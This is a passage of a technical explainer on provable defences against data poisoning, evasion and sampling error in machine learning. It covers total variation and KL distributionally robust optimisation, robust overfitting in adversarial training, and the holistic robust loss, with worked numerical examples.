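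In the worst case, the poisoner's term is αΔ, where Δ is the largest distance between two possible examples, and the penalty for poisoning is αΔλ(θ). The total variation formula adds α times the difference between M and the lowest losses, and that difference can't exceed Δλ(θ). On the clean sample, the total variation bound is therefore never higher than the Wasserstein bound and can be much lower. The Wasserstein ball makes sense when the trainer has some reason to believe that false records resemble true ones.

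Farokhi tested the penalties on 1,599 red wines with quality scores, 506 Boston neighbourhoods with house prices, and 48,842 census records labelled by income, using half of each dataset for training. The attacks replaced the inputs of some records with random noise, set some wines' scores to the maximum of ten, or reversed some income labels. The regularised models predicted wine scores much better than unregularised ones under heavy poisoning, but did worse without poisoning. Regularisation also helped on the other two datasets. The attacks were crude, and the experiments compared various penalty strengths rather than using a radius computed from the theorem, so the results support regularisation as a defence but don't test the guarantee.

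### What trimming has to assume

A guarantee for trimming must rule out clean examples like the snow-covered stop sign, or at least limit how much they contribute to the average loss. More generally, Bennouna and Van Parys point out that removing outliers is sound only if the clean distribution has some known structure, such as a normal shape or a bounded variance. Without that structure, no example can be called an outlier, since 1% of the clean examples could each have a loss of 100 and together contribute 1.0 to the average.

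It is enough to assume that the average squared loss on clean data is at most σ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that any share α of the clean examples contributes at most σ√α to the average loss, which for σ = 1 is 0.1 at α = 0.01 and 0.32 at α = 0.1. The clean examples that trimming wrongly discards therefore contribute no more than this. A false example that survives trimming also does limited damage, because its loss is no higher than that of the clean example discarded in its place. The worst-case loss also rests on an assumption, that M is finite. The trainer can try to compute M for a given network, but σ depends on clean data that nobody has seen.

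Steinhardt, Koh and Liang gave an early guarantee of this kind in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). The defender removes outliers and trains on what is left, while the attacker adds false examples that can survive the removal. They computed an approximate upper bound on the loss that any such attack can cause, and an attack that often came close to it. Even with a simple defence, classifiers resisted attack well on two image tasks, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart and telling dogs from fish. On film reviews, adding 3% false data could raise the test error from 12% to 23%. The bound assumes that the sample is large and that outliers among the clean data, which are rare but genuine examples, have little effect on the model.

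### Trimming inside a robust loss

Some later methods combine the two strategies because they have to protect rare groups and resist false data at once. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) addresses classifiers that are accurate on average but fail on a minority whose members the training data do not identify. If every group makes up at least a share s of the population, no group's average loss can exceed CVaR_s, the average loss over the share s of the population with the highest losses. Minimising CVaR_s therefore protects all groups, even when group membership is unknown.

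It also gives false examples a lot of weight. If 5% of the examples are false and have the highest losses, they make up half of the worst tenth. Zhai and colleagues showed this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, with 5,049 training records. Training with CVaR gave lower and much less stable test accuracy than ordinary training. They then removed the 200 records with the highest losses, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 records, CVaR training became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, the results of ordinary training got only slightly worse, while those of CVaR training got much worse.

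This is a weaker objection to the total variation loss than it might seem. With s = 0.1, each of the worst examples gets ten times its ordinary weight. The total variation loss instead averages over the worst 1 − α, and a high-loss example in the sample keeps the weight it has in ordinary training. Only the term αM adds extra weight, and it applies to the worst possible example, which need not be false. In experiments by Bennouna and colleagues, a loss of this type lowered the test loss under random label flips.

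At each update, DORO computes the losses of a batch of examples, discards the highest share α, and averages the highest share s of the rest. In a batch of 100 with α = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the network ignores the single worst example and learns from roughly the next ten. Zhai and colleagues compared accuracy on the worst-served group in three datasets, including CelebA, where the task is to predict whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and CivilComments, where the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic.

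| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Trimming helped in all three, though on CivilComments the confidence intervals for the two CVaR methods overlap. A second version, using a different distance between distributions, also improved worst-group accuracy throughout, but its average accuracy on CelebA fell from 83.9% to 82.2%. These figures are all somewhat inflated, because Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the models and the values of s and α. They report that choosing well without such labels is very hard.

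The experiments also show that filtering can harm rare examples. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose as α went from zero to 0.005, then fell at higher values. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the photographs, so a filter that removes 1% of the data could remove the whole group.

The accompanying theorem bounds the loss on the worst group by the larger of three times the trimmed CVaR and 3σ√(α/(1 − α))/s. With σ = 1, s = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the second quantity is 3.0, while a two-class network that ignores its input has a loss of 0.69. The bound is therefore useless as a certificate at these values, though it does show how the damage grows with α.

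*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a smoother method, which still tends to overemphasise outliers even though it doesn't look for a single worst distribution. Its convergence result requires that filtering eventually remove the outliers' destabilising effect, which is again an assumption about the clean data.

### False training data and a changed test distribution

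*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert and colleagues, 2023) combines both allowances in one distance, the smallest Wasserstein distance between two distributions after a share α of one of them has been changed. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within ρ of the training distribution under this distance. If at most a share α of the training distribution is false, and the test distribution is within Wasserstein distance ρ of the clean distribution, the set contains the test distribution and the two-line argument for an upper bound applies.

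Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, accept this but argue that the method is unsuitable for poisoned training data. The bound on how far its solution falls short of the best one grows with the number of input dimensions. When ρ shrinks to zero, the objective also becomes a variant of CVaR that puts all its weight on the fraction 1 − α of examples with the highest losses. They call this the opposite of robust estimation, because a method for resisting outliers should reduce to ordinary robust estimation when the test distribution no longer shifts.

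The objection is right if the aim is to recover the clean model, and it would apply equally to the total variation loss. It is much weaker against a certificate, which has to include the high losses because they may be genuine. The disagreement is about what the trainer is willing to assume.

Li and colleagues assume that the clean inputs have bounded variance in every direction, and they handle evasion and poisoning separately. Their model is linear, so its prediction depends on a weighted sum of an input's features, with weights w. For suitable losses, allowing the test inputs to move by an average distance of ρ adds a penalty proportional to ρ times the size of w, as in Farokhi's method. Computing this penalty requires no data, so the poisoner can't affect it. The rest of the objective is the average loss on the clean examples, and each step of minimising it requires a weighted average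 of their inputs. The algorithm estimates this average with a robust mean, which a share α of arbitrary points can shift by only a limited amount.

They prove that the resulting model's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most a constant times √α, even if the poisoner sees the whole sample first. The constant depends on the variance of the clean inputs and the size of the best w, but not on the number of dimensions. The sample size must still grow with the dimension, roughly as d/α for d-dimensional inputs. With 3,072 pixel values and α = 0.01, this means about 300,000 examples, before constants and logarithms. The proof also applies only to losses that are convex in w, so it does not extend to neural networks.

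## Finite samples: why adversarial training overfits, and a correction

Adversarial training allows for perturbed inputs, and the total variation loss allows for false training examples, but both treat the clean sample as the whole population. The resulting problem is clearest in long runs of adversarial training, which lead to robust overfitting: after a certain point, the network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones.

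### How the attacked test error rises

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the error on perturbed test images throughout training. The attacker ran PGD for ten steps and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to θ, dropped after 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and again after 150. The error on perturbed test images reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first drop, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on perturbed training images kept falling.

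Ordinary training rarely behaves like this. Practitioners usually train for as long as they can, because the test loss tends to go on falling even after a network has memorised its training set. Rice and colleagues found the opposite pattern on four image datasets:

| Dataset | Limit per pixel value | Lowest attacked test error | Attacked test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
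| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

With a limit on Euclidean distance instead, the error rose by only 1.2 to 5.7 points on the three sets of small images, but on ImageNet it rose from 63.0% to 94.8%. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training networks that another group had released.

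When Bennouna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, the test loss increased drastically and the error rate less so, because the network became more confident in its mistakes. A population certificate bounds the loss, so it has to cover the larger increase.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the network from the epoch with the lowest error on held-out data. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a smaller network, a ResNet18. The network they selected had an error of 46.9% on attacked test images, almost the same as the best epoch's 46.7%. Other standard remedies did worse without early stopping. Two penalties on large parameters left the final error at 53.0% and 55.2%. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, gave 48.8%, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, gave 49.1%. Only extra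 data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 additional images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, the error fell to 40.2% at the best epoch, but it fluctuated so much that its average at the end was 47.1%.

These results also changed the ranking of training methods. Plain adversarial training reached an attacked error of 42.3% at its best epoch, compared with the 43.4% reported in the TRADES paper for the same network design and attack. The TRADES figure had looked like a substantial advance on plain adversarial training, but Rice and colleagues showed that it depended on stopping early. When they trained TRADES to convergence, its attacked error was 50.6%.

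Longer training harmed networks of every width, but wider networks eventually reached a lower attacked test error, so network size does not seem to be the cause. Bennouna and colleagues cite these experiments as showing that adversarial training removes the advantage of larger models, but Rice and colleagues do not report this. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the rise in attacked test error either, and their best epochs were worse.

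Early stopping has two drawbacks. Bennouna and colleagues point out that the error changes steeply around the best epoch, so the choice of when to stop may be unstable on smaller datasets. Early stopping also gives no upper bound on the attacked loss, because the held-out error comes from PGD, which may miss the worst perturbations.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

Two years earlier, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had reported that an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 fitted the perturbed training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of the perturbed test images correctly. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of its errors appeared only under attack.

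They then proved that a gap of this kind arises even in a simple model. Each example has d features and a label of +1 or −1. Each feature's mean has size about 1 and opposite signs in the two classes, and each feature has independent Gaussian noise. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and takes the sign of the sum.

Suppose there are 10,000 features and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A trainer with a single example can use its features, multiplied by its label, as the weights. On a new example, the weighted sum then averages about 10,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.25 can change the weighted sum by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. The absolute weights add up to about 40,700, mostly because of the noise in the one training example,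 so the attacker can shift the weighted sum by about 10,200 and make the classifier wrong about half the time.

More examples reduce the damage, because averaging them makes the weights less noisy. With ten examples, the sum of the absolute weights falls to about 15,000 and the attacker can shift the total by only 3,800, which is too little to cause many errors. In general, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learning method, linear or not, needs that many, up to a factor of log d. For fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy therefore grows roughly as √d, even though one example is enough for clean accuracy.

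The result depends on the data. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1, and linear classifiers again need far more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes small perturbations and needs no more examples than an ordinary one. Most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or white, which may explain why robustness is much easier to achieve there than on CIFAR-10. Adding a rounding step reduced the number of MNIST images that training required.

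Some of the extra examples do not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, divide the attacked error into ordinary mistakes and predictions that change under perturbation. The second part doesn't depend on the true labels, so training on unlabelled images can reduce it. This fits the improvement that Rice and colleagues got from their extra images. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen the gap between a robust model and an ordinary one.

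The sample-size results explain why the attacked test error is so much higher than the attacked training error, but not why the attacked test error starts to rise partway through training.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

Bennouna and colleagues analyse the gap. Let A and B be two independent clean samples of the same size, and let θ_A and θ_B be the networks with the lowest average perturbed loss on each. Let L(θ, S) be the average loss of a network θ on a sample S, and let B[θ] be the sample B after an attacker has moved each example to the worst position for θ.

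As in the two-sample argument for ordinary training, B serves as new data for θ_A and as training data for θ_B. The expected gap between the attacked test loss and the attacked training loss is therefore

gap = average of { L(θ_A, B[θ_A]) − L(θ_B, B[θ_B]) }

The proof adds and subtracts one term, the loss of θ_A on images perturbed to fool θ_B:

gap = average of { L(θ_A, B[θ_B]) − L(θ_B, B[θ_B]) }
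 + average of { L(θ_A, B[θ_A]) − L(θ_A, B[θ_B]) }

The first line compares two networks on the same attacked images. If θ_B has the lowest possible loss on those images, this line is the ordinary overfitting gap on already attacked data, and it can't be negative. The second line compares two attacks on the same network. It can't be negative either, because B[θ_A] contains the worst perturbations against θ_A. Bennouna and colleagues call this second line the adversary shift.

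Suppose θ_B has an average loss of 0.5 on its own attacked training images. θ_A has a loss of 0.8 on those same perturbed images, which rises to 1.1 when the attacker targets θ_A instead. Half of the total gap of 0.6 comes from ordinary overfitting and half from the change of adversary. Bennouna and colleagues interpret a large shift as a sign that the network has adapted too closely to the particular perturbations it was trained on.

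The theorem assumes that θ_B is the best network both against an attacker who can respond and against the fixed set B[θ_B]. This is a saddle-point assumption, meaning that neither the trainer nor the attacker could do better by changing strategy alone. It holds when the loss is convex in the parameters, as in logistic regression. Neural networks aren't guaranteed to satisfy it, but Bennouna and colleagues cite work suggesting that they may do so approximately.

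Without the assumption, the total gap is still non-negative, because no network has a lower average perturbed loss on B than θ_B. But the first line can be negative, because perturbations designed for θ_B may raise its loss more than they raise θ_A's. In that case, the theorem no longer separates the gap into ordinary overfitting and adversary shift.

Even with the assumption, the theorem compares adversarial training with ordinary training on attacked data, not on clean data. It therefore doesn't fully support Bennouna and colleagues' claim that it explains why adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training. In a logistic regression without an intercept, for instance, ε can be so large that the best robust model has all its weights at zero. Its loss is then log 2 on every example and its gap is zero, while ordinary training on clean data still has a positive gap. The theorem also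 covers only networks that minimise the training loss exactly, so it can't show that the test loss will rise during training.

### Other explanations

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proposes a rival explanation, that the network keeps the features that identify each class but also memorises noise in the training images, which an attacker can exploit. The paper followed the test images that a network classified correctly under attack at its best epoch but not at the end of training. The final network still classified these images correctly when they were not perturbed. This explanation is compatible with a large adversary shift, because networks trained on different samples memorise different noise, so the worst perturbations for one are not the worst for another.

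*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead examines features that several classes share, and mentions earlier explanations based on label noise and on the losses of individual examples. It also shows that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is much weaker at ε = 2/255 than at larger radii. This fits the theorem, since there is no adversary to change at ε = 0. But it fits the sample-size results equally well, because the number of examples needed in the simple model also grows with ε.

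Why adversarial training overfits remains an open question in 2026. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further explanations, including the complexity a network needs to represent a robust classifier and the stability of training. Catastrophic overfitting, which occurs when the trainer uses a single gradient step to perturb each image, seems to be a separate problem. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that accuracy under multi-step attacks then drops abruptly from its peak to almost zero, whereas robust overfitting is gradual.

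A certificate must account for the difference between the sample and the population, even if it doesn't explain what causes robust overfitting. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) attributes robust overfitting in Wasserstein training mainly to not accounting for this difference.

### How unlikely a misleading sample is

Suppose half the photographs in a population show cats and half show dogs, but 60% of a random sample of n photographs show cats. Every sequence of n cats and dogs has the same probability, 2^(−n), or about e^(−0.693n). About e^(0.673n) of these sequences contain 60% cats, so the chance of such a sample is roughly e^(−0.020n). This is 0.13 for a hundred photographs and two in a billion for a thousand. The estimate is crude for small samples (the exact chance of at least 60 cats in 100 is 0.028), but the exponential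 rate is right.

The rate 0.020 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the sample from the population. For distributions P and Q over a finite number of outcomes,

KL(P, Q) = sum over outcomes of P × log(P/Q)

and here 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) = 0.020. Sanov's theorem, a central result of large deviations theory, extends the calculation to any number of outcomes. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, state a version for finite samples. If D has K possible outcomes, then

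Pr( KL(D_n, D) > r ) ≤ (n + 1)^K × e^(−rn)

For the cats and dogs, K = 2, so with n = 1,000 and r = 0.02 the right-hand side is 0.002. As n increases, the first factor grows much more slowly than the second shrinks, so the chance of a misleading sample falls essentially like e^(−rn).

The corresponding ambiguity set is the KL ball, which contains every distribution D′ with KL(D_n, D′) ≤ r. The order of the arguments matters because the KL divergence isn't symmetric. Suppose a sample of 100 photographs contains none taken at night, and D′ has 2% night-time photographs but otherwise matches the sample. The chance of drawing no night-time photographs in 100 draws from D′ is 0.98^100, or 13%. KL(D_n, D′) is −log 0.98 = 0.0202, and e^(−100 × 0.0202) is also 13%.

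With the arguments reversed, KL(D′, D_n) is infinite, because D′ gives positive probability to an example the sample lacks. A ball defined that way therefore contains only reweightings of the observed examples. Van Parys and colleagues note that a lot of earlier work used the reversed order and so ignored many distributions that could have produced the data.

They also prove that, with finitely many outcomes, the worst expected loss over the KL ball is the smallest continuous bound whose chance of underestimating the true loss falls at least as fast as e^(−rn), whatever the true distribution. Any other continuous formula with this guarantee gives a value at least as high for every sample.

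### The worst loss in the ball

Finding the worst distribution seems to require a search over every possible example. A dual formula, which Bennouna and colleagues take from Van Parys and colleagues, reduces this to a search for a single number a:

worst loss = min over a ≥ M of { a − e^(−r) × exp( average of log(a − ℓ) under D_n ) }

where M is again the network's highest possible loss.

It takes only a few steps to show that the worst loss can't exceed the right-hand side. Take any D′ in the ball and any a ≥ M. Since a − ℓ is never negative, its average under D′ is at least the contribution from the training examples. Let w be the factor by which D′ changes the weight of each training example, so that this contribution is the average of w × (a − ℓ) under D_n. An average is never less than the corresponding geometric mean, so the contribution is at least

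exp( average of log w + average of log(a − ℓ) )

The average of log w is −KL(D_n, D′), which is at least −r. The average of a − ℓ under D′ is therefore at least e^(−r) × exp( average of log(a − ℓ) ), and rearranging gives the bound. Proving that some a attains the bound takes a longer argument.

The poisoning example had ten losses, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 2.0, with an average of 0.40 and M = 5. Suppose each makes up a tenth of a large sample. At r = 0.01, the worst-case average loss is 0.486. At r = 0.05, it is 0.663 and the best a is M. The worst distribution at r = 0.05 raises the weight of the loss of 2.0 from 10% to 14.5% and puts 3.8% of its mass on an unseen example with a loss of 5.

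To correct adversarial training, the trainer uses the perturbed loss ℓ^N in place of ℓ:

minimise over θ: max { average of ℓ^N(θ, z) under D′ : KL(D_n, D′) ≤ r }

If D is in the ball, the minimised value is an upper bound on the test loss under attack. The bound also covers the adversary shift, because ℓ^N is the loss under the worst attack on whichever network the trainer considers. The minimised objective is the HR loss with α = 0, and Bennouna and colleagues report that it reduces robust overfitting.

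### Why this resembles a penalty on variance

When r is small, Van Parys and colleagues show that the ball adds a margin proportional to √r times the standard deviation of the loss. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive almost the same penalty from a ball that only changes the weights of the training examples. If u_i is the change in the weight of example i, their ball requires the squares of these changes to add up to at most 2r/n. The changes must total zero, so the increase in the average loss is

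sum of u_i × (ℓ_i − average loss)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(2r) times the standard deviation of the loss. The maximum is reached when each u_i is proportional to ℓ_i minus the average, provided that this leaves no weight negative. The worst-case loss is then exactly

average loss + √(2r) × standard deviation of the loss

For the ten losses above, the standard deviation is 0.546. At r = 0.01, the formula gives 0.477, close to the 0.486 from the KL ball. At r = 0.05, it gives 0.573 instead of 0.663, mainly because the variance of the observed losses does not reflect an unseen example with a loss of 5.

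If we ignore the slower factors and set e^(−rn) to 0.05, r is about 3/n and the margin is about 2.4 standard deviations divided by √n. For a standard deviation of 1 and n = 10,000, that is 0.024. Bennouna and Van Parys credit Lam and others with showing that a variance penalty is enough when the failure probability doesn't have to fall exponentially with n.

The robust version has a practical advantage over penalising the variance directly. The worst-case loss is convex in θ whenever the ordinary loss is, because a maximum of convex functions is convex, while a variance penalty can create several local minima. In Duchi and Namkoong's experiments, robust training improved accuracy on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones. Rare classes tend to have high losses, so they contribute a lot to the variance. Mislabelled examples also tend to gain weight, as they do with CVaR.

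### Why the ball misses every continuous distribution

So far we have assumed a finite number of outcomes. With continuous inputs, D gives the training examples probability zero, so the KL ball fails for the same reason as the total variation ball. The ratio inside the logarithm is infinite, which makes KL(D_n, D) infinite too, so the ball never contains D, however large r is. Bennouna and Van Parys illustrate the same weakness with two distributions that differ only by a tiny shift but have infinite KL divergence.

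Bennouna and Van Parys note that, for a single network chosen in advance, the worst loss over the ball can still be a valid bound with high probability even though the ball misses D. Only the distribution of that network's losses matters, and rounding the losses to finitely many values makes the earlier argument work again. But a certificate for a trained network has to hold for every θ at once. Suppose a network has a loss of 0 at exactly the training points and 5 everywhere else. At r = 0.05, its worst loss over the ball is (1 − e^(−0.05)) × 5 = 0.24, but its test loss is 5.

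Letting the training examples move a small distance δ fixes the bound. We divide the possible examples into K cells, each no wider than δ and containing only one label. We then spread the sample's mass in each cell over that cell in proportion to D. No mass moves farther than δ, and the new distribution, D′, differs from D only in how much mass each cell has. KL(D′, D) is therefore a sum over the K cells, so it is finite and Sanov's theorem applies. The memorising network also no longer gets a low bound, because a small shift in each training point raises the loss there to 5.

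Bennouna and colleagues use a more general form of this result from Dembo and Zeitouni's textbook on large deviations. This form also allows a share δ of the mass to move any distance.

For a single feature between 0 and 1 and a single label, δ = 0.1 requires ten cells. With n = 1,000 and r = 0.08, the chance that D lies outside the enlarged ball is at most 1,001^10 × e^(−80), or about 0.00002. Two features require a hundred cells and ten features require ten billion, so for images the number of cells is the main obstacle to a useful finite-sample guarantee. The small movement is easy to handle in adversarial training, since the trainer can make N slightly larger than the attacker's real limit.

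## One loss for all three: the holistic robust loss

Adversarial training allows for perturbed inputs, total variation DRO for false examples, and KL DRO for an unrepresentative sample. The holistic robust (HR) loss allows for all three at once. Like the others, it is the worst-case expected loss over an ambiguity set, but Bennouna and colleagues build the set in two steps.

### Two steps away from the sample

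The corruption step leads from the observed sample D_n to any distribution D′ with LP_N(D_n, D′) ≤ α. At most a share α of the mass moves outside N, and that share can go anywhere. The sampling step then leads from D′ to any distribution D″ with KL(D′, D″) ≤ r. The ambiguity set holds every distribution at the end of such a route:

U = { D″ : some D′ has LP_N(D_n, D′) ≤ α and KL(D′, D″) ≤ r }

The HR loss is the worst average loss over this set:

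L_HR(θ) = max { average of ℓ(θ, z) under D″ : D″ in U }

D_test should belong to U because the corruption and sampling steps can together reach it from D_n. If the trainer could restore the falsified examples and the evader then perturbed all n examples as it would perturb test inputs, the result would be a sample of n examples from D_test. The corruption step can reach this sample from D_n, because at most αn examples have changed completely and the rest have moved within N. By Sanov's theorem, D_test is unlikely to be more than r away from a sample drawn from it, so the sampling step can reach D_test. With continuous inputs, this last claim again requires a small extra movement δ, so N and α must be slightly larger than the attackers' real limits.

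### A framework for decisions in general

Bennouna and Van Parys proposed this set in 2022 for any decision based on data, such as how many newspapers to stock or which shares to buy. The loss depends on an uncertain outcome z, such as demand or returns. They name three causes of disappointing results on new data: statistical error, noise and misspecification. Noise is an error within N in any observation, for instance because an instrument has limited precision. Misspecification means that up to a share α of the observations carry no information.

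In that framework, the training data is noisy and the decision is evaluated on clean outcomes. An evader instead leaves the training data alone and perturbs the test inputs. The same kind of set works for both cases because both depend on how far a training example can be from its counterpart at test time.

For linear models, the perturbed loss has a simple formula, and some familiar methods are special cases. In regression with absolute errors, moving an input by a Euclidean distance of ε changes the prediction by at most ε times the size of the parameter vector. With α = 0 and r = 0, the HR loss is therefore the average error plus that amount, which is a form of ridge regularisation. In classification, the same settings give almost exactly the soft-margin support vector machine, a standard method from 1995 that fits a boundary with a wide margin on both sides. Bennouna and Van Parys illustrate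 the effect of r on 25 points, most of them in one class. As they raised r from 0 to 0.5, the classifier increasingly favoured the smaller class.

Their main experiment was on share portfolios, where the loss is the negative of the return. If the recorded returns contain errors that add up to at most ε, a portfolio's true return can be lower than its recorded return by at most ε times its largest holding. Allowing for noise therefore discourages putting too much money into one company. They compared five methods on 100 companies from the S&P 500, trying 2,000 parameter settings for each method. In each of ten trials, they chose the settings and trained on 90 trading days, then measured the returns over the next 60.

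The HR portfolios returned an average of 0.95% over 30 days. The next best method, which balances average return against CVaR, returned 0.15%, while Wasserstein DRO lost 0.08% and KL DRO lost 1.09%. HR was slightly riskier than Wasserstein DRO, losing an average of 11.7% in the worst fifth of cases compared with 11.3%. This is weak evidence that the HR set is better, because the returns had a standard deviation of about 10% and the trials were only 30 trading days apart, so their test periods overlapped.

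### Reducing the search to n + 1 points

The definition of the HR loss involves a search over infinitely many distributions, many of them continuous. Bennouna and Van Parys proved that it is enough to consider n + 1 points. These are the n training examples, each in its worst perturbed position, and one point with the highest possible loss M. The HR loss is then exactly the solution of a finite problem:

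maximise p_1 ℓ^N(θ, z_1) + … + p_n ℓ^N(θ, z_n) + p_0 M

subject to

q_i + s_i = 1/n for each i from 1 to n
s_1 + … + s_n ≤ α
q_0 + q_1 + … + q_n = 1
p_0 + p_1 + … + p_n = 1
sum over i from 0 to n of q_i log(q_i/p_i) ≤ r

with no variable below zero.

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s_i | Weight that the corruption step moves from example i to the highest-loss point |
| q_i | Weight that example i keeps after the corruption step |
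| q_0 | Weight of the highest-loss point after the corruption step, equal to the sum of the s_i |
| p_i | Final weight of example i, after the sampling step |
| p_0 | Final weight of the highest-loss point |

The objective is linear in these variables and the constraints are convex, so standard optimisation software can solve the problem once the perturbed losses and M are known.

We can show that no other points are needed. Take any D′ and D″ that the two steps allow, and a transport plan from D_n to D′ that moves at most a share α of the mass outside N. For each example i, we shift all the mass that moved from it within N to its worst perturbed position. We shift the mass that moved outside N to the highest-loss point. The new D′ still respects the limit α. We then make the same shifts in D″, in the same proportions, and send any mass D″ has where D′ has none to the highest-loss point.

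No shift lowers the loss, because the perturbed loss is the highest loss within N and M is the highest loss anywhere. The shifts can't increase the KL divergence, because applying the same shifts to two distributions never makes them easier to tell apart. The new D″ is therefore in the ambiguity set, has an average loss at least as high as that of the old D″, and puts all its mass on the n + 1 points.

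Bennouna and Van Parys also show that the trainer can finish the corruption step before starting the sampling step. As in total variation DRO, the corruption step replaces the lowest losses, up to a share α, with M, except that the losses are now the perturbed ones. The KL formula then gives the HR loss from these shifted losses:

L_HR(θ) = min over a ≥ M of { a − e^(−r) × exp( average of log(a − shifted loss) ) }

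The order works because replacing a loss ℓ with M reduces the average of log(a − ℓ) most when ℓ is smallest. This is true for every a, so the worst replacement does not depend on a.

Computing the HR loss therefore requires only sorting the losses and searching for one number. With a neural network, it is much harder to find M and the perturbed losses. Adversarial training already has this difficulty with the perturbed losses.

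### A worked example

Suppose ten training examples have clean losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0, with an average of 0.50. As before, each stands for a tenth of a large sample. The worst perturbations raise these losses to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0, with an average of 0.90. Let α = 0.1, r = 0.05 and M = 4.0, which means the network never gives the right class a probability below 0.018.

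The corruption step replaces the perturbed loss of 0.2 with 4.0. The total rises from 9.0 to 12.8, so the average is now 1.28.

For the sampling step, the best a is about 6.37. The average of log(a − ℓ) over the ten shifted losses is then 1.591, and exp(1.591) is 4.91. Since e^(−0.05) is 0.951, the HR loss is

6.37 − 0.951 × 4.91 = 1.70

The proof of the KL formula compares an average with a geometric mean. The two are equal only if the weight times (a − ℓ) is the same for every example. Here a = 6.37, so each final weight is proportional to 1/(6.37 − ℓ).

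| Clean loss | Perturbed loss | Weight after corruption step | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.077 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.078 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.080 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.082 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.087 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.096 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.139 |
| Highest-loss point | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.197 |

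Evasion added 0.40 to the average loss, poisoning added 0.38 and statistical error added 0.42. The highest-loss point accounts for 0.79 of the final 1.70, although the training data contain no such point. The result therefore depends heavily on M. If M were 8.0, the HR loss would be 2.55, which is worse than the 2.30 of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability.

The bound is much tighter for error rates, where M is 1. Suppose a network misclassifies 10% of its training examples under the worst perturbations. With α = 0.05, the corruption step raises this to 15%. With r = 0.01, the sampling step raises it to 20.5%, the largest error rate whose KL divergence from a sample with 15% errors is at most 0.01. The initial 10% must include every training example that an evader can make the network misclassify, and PGD may miss some.

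### The special cases

The trainer can switch off an allowance by setting α or r to zero, or by letting N contain only the zero perturbation. This gives eight losses, including all the ones from which the HR loss was built. Here are their values for the ten examples:

| Allowances | Resulting loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training loss | 0.50 |
| Evasion | Adversarial training | 0.90 |
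| Poisoning | Total variation DRO | 0.89 |
| Statistical error | KL DRO | 0.72 |
| Evasion and poisoning | Total variation formula with perturbed losses | 1.28 |
| Evasion and statistical error | KL DRO with perturbed losses | 1.20 |
| Poisoning and statistical error | Total variation step, then KL step | 1.33 |
| All three | HR loss | 1.70 |

Combining evasion and poisoning is closely related to the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, a classical distance between probability distributions that gives LP_N its name. If N is a ball of radius ε and α is also ε, the corruption step reaches exactly the distributions within a Lévy–Prokhorov distance of ε. In 2006, other researchers proposed an approximate way to compute the worst loss over these distributions. Bennouna and Van Parys believe their formula is the first exact one.

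### Why separate defences do not add up

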